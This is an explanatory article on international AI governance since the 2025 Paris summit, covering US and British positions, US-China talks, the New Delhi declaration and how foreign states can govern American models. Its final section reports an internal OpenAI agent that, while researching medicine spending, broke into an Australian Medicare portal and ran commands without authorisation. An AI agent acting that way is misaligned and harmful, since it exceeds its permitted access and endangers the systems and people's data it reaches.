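# International AI governance without the United States since 2025

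## What did the United States and Britain decline to sign in Paris?

In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. International AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and shared expectations through which states manage AI together. Much of it concerns everyday matters such as privacy, jobs and access to technology. A smaller part is AI safety coordination, in which governments work together on testing, standards, incident reporting and limits for the most capable models. The United States led much of that work until January 2025. Since the summit, President Donald Trump's administration has opposed what it calls global governance of AI. Other governments have continued without American federal support, but it is unclear how much they can achieve because American companies build most of the leading models.

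Officials call the most capable models frontier AI. The usual definition comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

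Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test such models for dangerous capabilities like breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the same week of November 2023. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

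### Before Paris

The first AI safety summit took place the same week, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of a system whose aims differ from theirs. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, then develop national policies to match, including tools for safety testing and public bodies able to use them.

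The declaration was not binding. The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed joint testing of the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, in a statement published by the UK government (2023). China was not in this group. All the companies except France's Mistral AI were American or American-owned.

Six months later, in May 2024, leaders met again at a summit hosted by South Korea. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the same eleven signatories as the Bletchley testing statement, including the United States. They agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. A second-tier text for ministers was backed by 27 countries and the EU, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul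 Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul.

The United States had helped write most of the international texts on AI that preceded the Paris declaration, and it was also active outside the summits. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-sponsored resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In November 2024 American officials hosted the first meeting of the AI safety institutes' network in San Francisco.

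Trump changed US AI policy shortly after his inauguration, before his vice president reached Paris. He repealed President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had placed guardrails on AI development, and signed his own order to remove barriers to American innovation, as The Hill reported in *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*.

### The text, clause by clause

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The hosts had already moved the series away from its original subject. According to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote adoption of AI and investment in France.

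The declaration, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, has six numbered paragraphs and fewer than a thousand words. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes it as a non-binding instrument, so signatories are not legally required to follow it.

In the version the Prime Minister of Canada published, paragraph 1 is a preamble with three guiding principles: science, "solutions" (mainly open AI models) and policy standards. In paragraph 2, the signatories endorse an open and inclusive approach and stress the urgency of helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

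Paragraph 3 is the longest. Its six priorities are:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- closer international cooperation on governance.

The statement then sets out three practical steps. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meant to support shared data, open models, audits and computing power. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's impact on jobs. All EU member states approved the statement before the summit, but Italy declared in an annex to the Council of the European Union's *End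 of written procedure* (2025) that it knew too little about the platform to say whether it would join.

In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on topics ranging from safety and human rights to linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. One sentence in this paragraph was weakened at the last minute. In the draft of 7 February, which EU delegations received as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. In the version of 11 February, they only took note of discussions in international forums. Neither version shows who wanted the change.

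Paragraph 5 deals with safety in three sentences. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments that came from them, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency. Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events, including China's World AI Conference.

The Paris statement leaves out a great deal compared with the Bletchley text. It uses the word "risks" only once, in reference to misinformation. It does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, the testing of models before release or the safety institutes. Ignorance cannot explain these omissions, because Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had published the first *International AI Safety Report* about a week before the summit, after coordinating the work of more than a hundred contributors.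 CSIS describes a lively discussion of extreme risks at side events around Paris, almost none of which appears in the official documents.

A signatory, then, took on very little. The text contains no deadline, budget, reporting duty or rule for any company.

### Who signed

News outlets on the day gave different numbers of countries that signed the statement. Computer Weekly, in *AI Action Summit*, gave 61. CSIS also gives 61, but includes regional blocs. The Brussels Times, in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), gave 58. The discrepancy probably comes from the first list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which had 73 entries because it mixed states with UN bodies, research institutes and a company, and listed Estonia twice. The Canadian version removes the duplicate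 and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 states plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil and all 27 EU members signed the Paris statement. The absence of the United States and Britain made the news, but Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye are also missing from the list, though all four had joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Their absence attracted little notice, presumably because they had not led the earlier work as the United States and Britain had.

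### The American refusal

Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the best public evidence of what the administration thought, though it is poor evidence about the declaration, which he never mentioned. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety. He said that American technology would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. He also said that the administration would favour workers, and that AI would make them more productive without replacing them.

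Vance also argued that the companies most eager for safety rules are often the ones that already dominate the market, and that governments should ask whether such rules serve the public or the incumbents. This is a serious point about regulation in general, since a large firm can absorb compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. But it hardly applies to the Paris text, which contained no such rules and included a line against market concentration.

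Vance criticized laws already in force in Europe, naming the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to police illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He also warned that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that "America cannot and will not accept that". The Associated Press called the speech a rebuke to Europe in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), which the Los Angeles Times ran. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the view that developers should not need approval in advance.

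Vance did say that America wanted to partner with everyone in the room, and that this would require international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. Near the end of his speech, he acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

The statement contained no regulation, but CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reports are second-hand but consistent with the text. If they are right, no late edit could have won an American signature, because two of the disputed words are in the title. The reports also suggest that frontier safety had little to do with the refusal. The Americans and their French hosts were closer on safety than the headlines implied, and CSIS notes that Macron and Vance both preferred to talk about opportunity and investment.

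### The British refusal

Britain gave different reasons. On the day, a spokesman for the prime minister said that the declaration did not reflect Britain's positions "on opportunity and security", and added, "This isn't about the US", as LBC reported in *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told MLex only that there were areas Britain "didn't quite agree with". Lord Vallance, a science minister, gave a fuller explanation in a written answer on 26 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security.

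On 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government would have needed removed before it could sign. Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham with a letter that named no clause and repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

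The text of the Paris statement supports Britain's complaint about national security. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, which explains why it has no passage on weapons. But a civilian chatbot that helps an amateur make a pathogen is also a national security problem, and the Bletchley Declaration covered that kind of danger while the Paris statement did not. Britain's complaint about governance is harder to assess. Paragraph 4 is vague, but so was much of the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted and signed.

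Many observers suspected that Britain was simply staying close to the United States. Twycross pointed out that Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and a government merely copying the Americans would have been unlikely to sign the one on sustainability. But Britain could have taken the milder option of signing and publishing a reservation, much as Italy did about the platform. It supported the suspicion by choosing the more visible course on the same day as the United States and never saying what wording it would have accepted. Britain's stated reasons are credible, but the public record does not show whether they would have been enough to stop it signing if the United States had signed.

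### Credibility lost, or a text not worth signing?

Critics at home thought that Britain had damaged itself. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, the fact-checking charity's head of AI, said that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. The worry has some force, because Britain had started the summit series and its influence rested on persuading others to sign agreements. But Dudfield was making a prediction on the day itself, and his organisation works on misinformation, the one risk that the Paris text did address.

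People who worry about extreme risks had different objections. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, urged countries not to sign because it found the draft vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS reports both reactions and says some European officials were so disappointed by the lack of results that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

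The two criticisms can be reconciled because Dudfield was concerned with what a refusal to sign would signal, and the Future of Life Institute with what the declaration contained. The institute had the stronger argument about the content, since the declaration did almost nothing for frontier safety and a government that signed it could claim progress where there was none. But the declaration's support for the two UN bodies had some value, as the General Assembly did set them up in August 2025. A state that cared about safety therefore had little reason to refuse to sign.

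### Refusing, leaving and opposing

Declining to sign a statement is a mild form of non-participation. The Paris statement went ahead with 58 states, and its platform and observatories did not need American consent. The signatories lost a powerful country's support and the appearance of consensus, but they did not lose any staff, money or access they had been relying on.

In Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a statement but did not leave the network of safety institutes. Leaving would have harmed its partners more, because they would have lost colleagues, test methods and a working link to the government under whose laws most frontier developers operate.

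Opposition is different because it makes cooperation harder for everyone else. A government can threaten tariffs, lobby against a resolution or press its allies to drop a law. Vance's remark about tightening the screws is an example, although he was objecting to rules for American companies, not to joint work between governments. For the states that signed, it was the most consequential remark of the summit. They could do without an American signature on a non-binding text, but any that wanted binding rules for frontier developers now had to consider that the United States might retaliate.

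## What does Washington reject, and what does it still join?

Since the Paris summit, the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI in speeches. Over the same period, it has signed a global declaration on AI, built an alliance around chips and minerals, and opened a dialogue with China about AI incidents. Other governments have to work out whether the speeches or these actions reflect American policy, because selective participation is harder to plan for than absence.

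### Policy at home

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and usually speaks for the administration on AI abroad. In February 2026, he told the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi, that since Trump's return the administration had repealed the "diffusion framework", a Biden-era export rule that had placed partners such as India in a "supposed second tier" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In the summer of 2025, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for winning what it calls the AI race through innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships.

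The US administration has kept some AI safety work under a different name. The renamed American safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still convened the international network of safety institutes in March 2026, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings. The analysis also cites April 2025 guidance in which the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

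Kratsios prefers rules for particular uses and industries in the private sector to new rules for AI as a whole. He accepts that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. He said the administration was helping legislators build a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship.

### What the speeches reject

In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's admiring *Kratsios On AI*. In New Delhi he said that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI, a position it has also taken in UN votes. He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintain an atmosphere of fear.

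Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). He also asked the world to stop saying "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The administration now uses "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI of every kind, so readers can't infer how capable a system is from the use of that word in its statements.

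Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day and said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, MeriTalk reported. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had just urged the meeting to cooperate internationally on AI's risks, but Kratsios replied that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News (2026) also quotes him conceding that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, a milder tone than in September, when he mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone.

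In these speeches, the United States rejects a body with authority over states. Kratsios said that the country supports international dialogue as long as it does not "drift toward global governance". In 2025 UN officials could answer that nobody was building such a body. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the American account a misrepresentation and said that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions. By the end of September 2026, his answer no longer covered everything under discussion. Singapore's foreign minister had raised the idea of a UN convention on AI safeguards, and more than 20 leaders had called for mandatory testing of new models and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

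### The case for national rules

The American case starts with who has the right to make the rules. Kratsios told the Council that Americans will regulate for Americans, and said, "You should do the same for your people." AI policy involves choices about children, speech, jobs and copyright, and countries disagree about all of them. A national legislature makes those choices for voters who can remove it, and it can amend a bad law the following year. An international regulator would answer to no electorate, and dozens of governments might have to agree before it could correct a mistake, which is a handicap when the leading models change every few months.

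This argument is persuasive for most of AI policy but weaker for frontier safety, because an American model can harm people who have no vote in the United States. Hürriyet Daily News mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia can pass laws against this, but it may struggle to enforce them against a company based in California.

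The argument also depends on Congress passing legislation. In February the national framework was still being developed. The examples Kratsios gave the Security Council in September were testing with frontier companies, clearinghouses for cybersecurity flaws, and existing law enforcement powers. Trump made the same point the next day in a social media post, quoted in Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'*: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The administration also does not extend its preference for local rules to the American states, whose AI laws it has tried to curb.

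Kratsios also calls adoption the critical bottleneck. Like Vance in Paris, he says that a focus on safety helps the dominant companies, and he adds that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He worries that fear could lead the world to abandon AI for decades, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, and that control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. A stronger version of his argument is that if a single body licensed models for the whole world, one overcautious or captured committee could delay a useful medical system for everyone. Under national rules, a country that waits can at least learn from one that goes ahead.

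The comparison with nuclear power does not quite support his argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to stop countries from diverting material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors, and much of the industry's trouble came from cost and domestic politics.

Power over AI is also already highly concentrated, even without a global regulator. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Four months earlier, Kratsios had promised governments in New Delhi that if American companies built their AI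 infrastructure, "it's yours". He was talking about data centres, not access to particular models, but a foreign buyer would be rash to ignore the shutdown.

The last part of the case concerns China. An agreement to hold back a model restrains only those who keep it, and cheating would be hard to detect from outside, so a country that complied could lose its lead to one that did not. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, observes that once American primacy counts as a matter of national security, the administration can describe slowing down as the dangerous option. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a defensive version of the argument, calling Chinese models dangerous and saying that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier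 (quoted in Frudd's *Bessent*, 2026). Each country sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

This is a serious objection to limits that nobody can verify, but it hardly applies to warning a rival about an accident or comparing test methods, since neither requires anyone to slow down. The administration's dealings with Beijing suggest that it accepts this distinction.

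### The incident channel with China

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*.

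The two governments then agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

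Trump played down the agreement. The Irish Times quotes him saying that the two men had not spent much time on AI and that he "would rather not integrate" with China while the United States was ahead. Bessent was more ambitious, saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This exchange would go further than a hotline because it would involve Chinese officials in the kind of technical work that the safety institutes do.

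On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so the account of its exact terms comes from a television interview.

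Trump's own statements also shifted. Within about a day of opposing globalist regulation in any form, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later spoke of "joint guardrails", as Frudd reports. He did not say what the regulations or guardrails would contain.

Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two governments held one in November as planned. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working, or what either side would count as an incident. The next Trump–Xi meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

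The written promises are only to talk and to build a hotline. Even so, Washington made them to the country whose likely cheating is its main reason for avoiding limits.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The administration had already signed a much broader text, the declaration that ended the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Nolan, 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. That figure was reported just after the summit closed. Other published counts run from 86 to 92, including a Brookings count of 92 three weeks later. The counts probably differ because some signatures came late and because only some counts include international organisations.

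The non-binding declaration calls for wider access to AI, more use of it in health care and education, and ethical safeguards. Nolan describes its principles as inclusive and human-centric. Similar language reportedly put American officials off in Paris, but it did not stop them from signing this declaration a year later.

Brookings notes that the New Delhi text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation on those terms while it opposes binding rules and new institutions. A simpler reason may also be that the United States had little to gain by snubbing India over a text that imposed no obligations, especially as India joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance on the sidelines of the same summit.

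The signature did little for frontier safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. In New Delhi, leading developers voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultures. These commitments are useful but don't address dangerous capabilities.

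### Pax Silica and the export programme

Washington launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals, and to reduce their dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel joined before India did. At the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He asked governments to stop approaching AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to digital sovereignty, the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. He defined a sovereign country as one that can contribute to the next breakthrough.

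Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the same meeting that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. He called it a "myth" that global governance of AI was developing at the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched the following month. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, later accused Washington of forming exclusive circles and making countries pick sides.

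The American AI Exports Program makes a similar offer to individual countries. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that they could buy American chips, infrastructure and models, keep sensitive data within their borders and build their own industries on this technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the supporting measures: the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers, and the Treasury is launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries pay. The administration therefore still works through multilateral institutions when they help to spread American technology, although the United States is the largest shareholder in this one.

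The measure closest to safety work is that CAISI will help develop shared standards so that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can work together securely. The rest of the reported plans for Pax Silica and the export programme deal with supply, finance and adoption. The plans include no joint testing of frontier models and no duty to report incidents, so they compete with the UN and WAICO for members without doing the work that advocates of global governance want.

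### The pattern

American conduct since the Paris summit falls into four groups.

| Response | Initiative | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | Network of safety institutes | Stayed in under CAISI's new name |
| Joined | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed a non-binding text, one of 88 signatories on Nolan's count |
| Joined | Dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | Agreed to both; whether they are operating is unclear |
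| Ignored | Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined to sign, but did not stop others from going ahead |
| Opposed | Global governance through the UN or WAICO | Rejected it in speeches from 2025 onwards |
| Opposed | Foreign rules for American technology companies | Warned governments in Paris, and later threatened trade measures |
| Replaced by a US-led alternative | Global governance of AI | Offered Pax Silica and its Declaration on AI Opportunity |
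| Replaced by a US-led alternative | National plans for technological self-sufficiency | Offered the American AI Exports Program |

Washington has rarely just ignored an initiative, which is the main reason "withdrawal" is the wrong word. It joins when a commitment is voluntary, or when it can settle the terms with one other government. It objects when a body is open to every state and might one day tell American companies what to do. The form of an initiative matters more than its subject: human control of AI was acceptable in a conversation with Xi, but Kratsios treats the UN's Global Dialogue as a threat even though it has no power to regulate anyone.

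Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the White House and its allies are isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She is probably right about that, since even Xi spoke in favour of human control. But the White House has many partners in the supply chain.

Governments that want to coordinate on frontier safety still have some room to work with Washington on shared test methods and incident warnings, because the administration has accepted this kind of cooperation, at least when it helps design it. It opposes measures like mandatory testing, verification and limits on development, so other states would have to attempt those without it. Some of the states best placed to try, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, are also members of Pax Silica, and a dispute with Washington over rules for frontier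 models could put their access to American chips at risk.

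## How can outsiders govern AI that is built in a country that stays out?

A government can inspect a factory on its own territory, question the managers and, if necessary, close it, but most governments have no such power over frontier AI because it is mostly built in the United States and China. Those two countries host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to *Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations. They also have nearly 70% of the top-tier AI researchers, according to *Digital swing states* in the Hindustan Times.

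These figures combine two countries, and the count of models is two years old. But American companies still produce the most powerful models, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

The location of the computers also matters less than it seems. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that whoever has legal authority over a company has authority over its models wherever they run. The clearest example is the 18-day shutdown of June 2026. Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version.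 Washington can therefore switch off an American model for users in Paris, a power the French government does not have over users in San Francisco.

### Control points from chip to harm

Outsiders still have some power over American models. How much they have depends on the stage a model has reached.

| Stage | What a foreign government can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exports of equipment, components and finished chips | Few countries make them, and the effect is slow |
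| Training | Data centres on its soil | The developer can train elsewhere |
| Testing | Evaluation by consent | The developer can refuse |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Officials may not know that the model exists |
| Release | Conditions of sale in its market | The developer can leave a small market |
| Harm | Liability and criminal law | The damage is done, and the evidence is abroad |

Outsiders are strongest at the first stage, the supply of hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading processors, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory used with them. Their governments can use ordinary legal powers to require export licences. But withholding an ASML machine today reduces the supply of chips only in a year or two, and the chips already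 in American data centres keep working. Governments also cannot use export licences to block only dangerous training runs, because harmless ones use the same hardware.

A country that hosts a data centre has a more precise tool, because it can make building permission or a grid connection conditional on security standards, reports of large training runs and inspections. This works only while the developer wants to train there, and a company with large sites in the United States can move the sensitive work home.

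A foreign institute can test a model before release if the developer grants access. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on this voluntary access. The developer's consent matters less once it wants to sell the model abroad, because a government can ban the sale of products that do not meet its rules. The EU's AI Act is the main attempt to use this power over frontier developers.

After an AI system causes harm, victims can sue. Prosecutors can also bring charges, because many countries' criminal laws cover acts abroad that cause harm at home. A judgment is easiest to enforce against a company with offices, staff or revenue in the court's country. Otherwise the court needs American help to collect a fine or obtain documents.

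### When does a developer comply?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models AI governance as a game between states. It examines the common assumption that a state acts against its own interest if it pauses work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. It finds that under certain conditions the game changes, and self-interest favours a moratorium. This result matters most for the United States and China. A state without a frontier developer has no such work to pause, so it has to change a foreign company's incentives instead.

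For conditions of sale, the company's calculation is simple. Suppose a coalition of countries agrees that nobody may sell a frontier model in their markets until it has passed certain tests. A developer that wants to maximise its profit will comply when:

**profit from the coalition's markets > cost of compliance + cost of delay**

The following numbers are invented. A developer makes $10 billion a year in profit worldwide. The tests and paperwork cost it $0.6 billion a year. It releases one major model a year, and delaying that model everywhere for three months costs it another $1.4 billion in business lost to rivals. Complying therefore costs $2 billion a year.

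| Coalition (invented) | Share of the developer's profit | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mid-sized country | 3% | $0.3 billion | $2 billion | Leaves the market |
| Four such countries | 12% | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | Leaves the market |
| The four and a large trading bloc | 25% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Complies |

The break-even point is 20% of the developer's profit. The cost of complying doesn't rise as more members join, but only if they all accept the same tests. If six countries each required different tests, they could add more to the developer's costs than to its reasons for staying.

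The developer could also lose less by releasing the model on time everywhere else and delaying it only in the coalition. Delay would then cost it a quarter of a year's profit from the coalition's markets instead of $1.4 billion. Complying with the four countries' rules would cost $0.6 billion in testing and $0.3 billion in delay, less than the $1.2 billion at stake, so the developer would comply. The break-even point falls to 8%. A small coalition can therefore get its tests done, but the model would already be in use in the rest of the world, where someone could turn it against the coalition's members.

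So far the example assumes that the company believes the threat. It may doubt it, because a ban would also hurt the coalition, whose hospitals, banks and software companies would lose a product they rely on. If the company sees only a 50% chance that the largest coalition will enforce its rule, it expects to lose $1.25 billion by ignoring the rule and will not spend $2 billion to comply. It would comply only if it put the chance of enforcement above 80%. Washington can lower that chance by threatening the coalition with tariffs, without giving the company anything.

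Conditions of sale only affect models that a developer wants to sell. If the same company has a stronger model that it uses only to write its own software and run its own research, it has no sales of that model to lose in the coalition, however many members the coalition has. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to that model.

A coalition could try to address this by making sales of the public model depend on how the company handles its internal models. In principle, that would put the $2.5 billion at stake again. But officials would have to find out that an internal model existed and what it was doing, and the company controls nearly all of that information.

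### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into an Australian government system. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the AI agent to research public spending on medicine as a test of its capabilities. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

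Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Medicare holds data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). The portal provides aggregate figures, mostly to researchers. The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

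The Australian government did not know about the intrusion for twelve weeks. OpenAI found it only on 11 August, in a review of past agent activity begun after a more serious incident in July. It waited until 10 September, another 30 days, to email a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

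OpenAI caused most of the delay, but jurisdiction does not explain all of it. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and Albanese said investigators would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Any country can improve its own detection without asking a foreign company or government.

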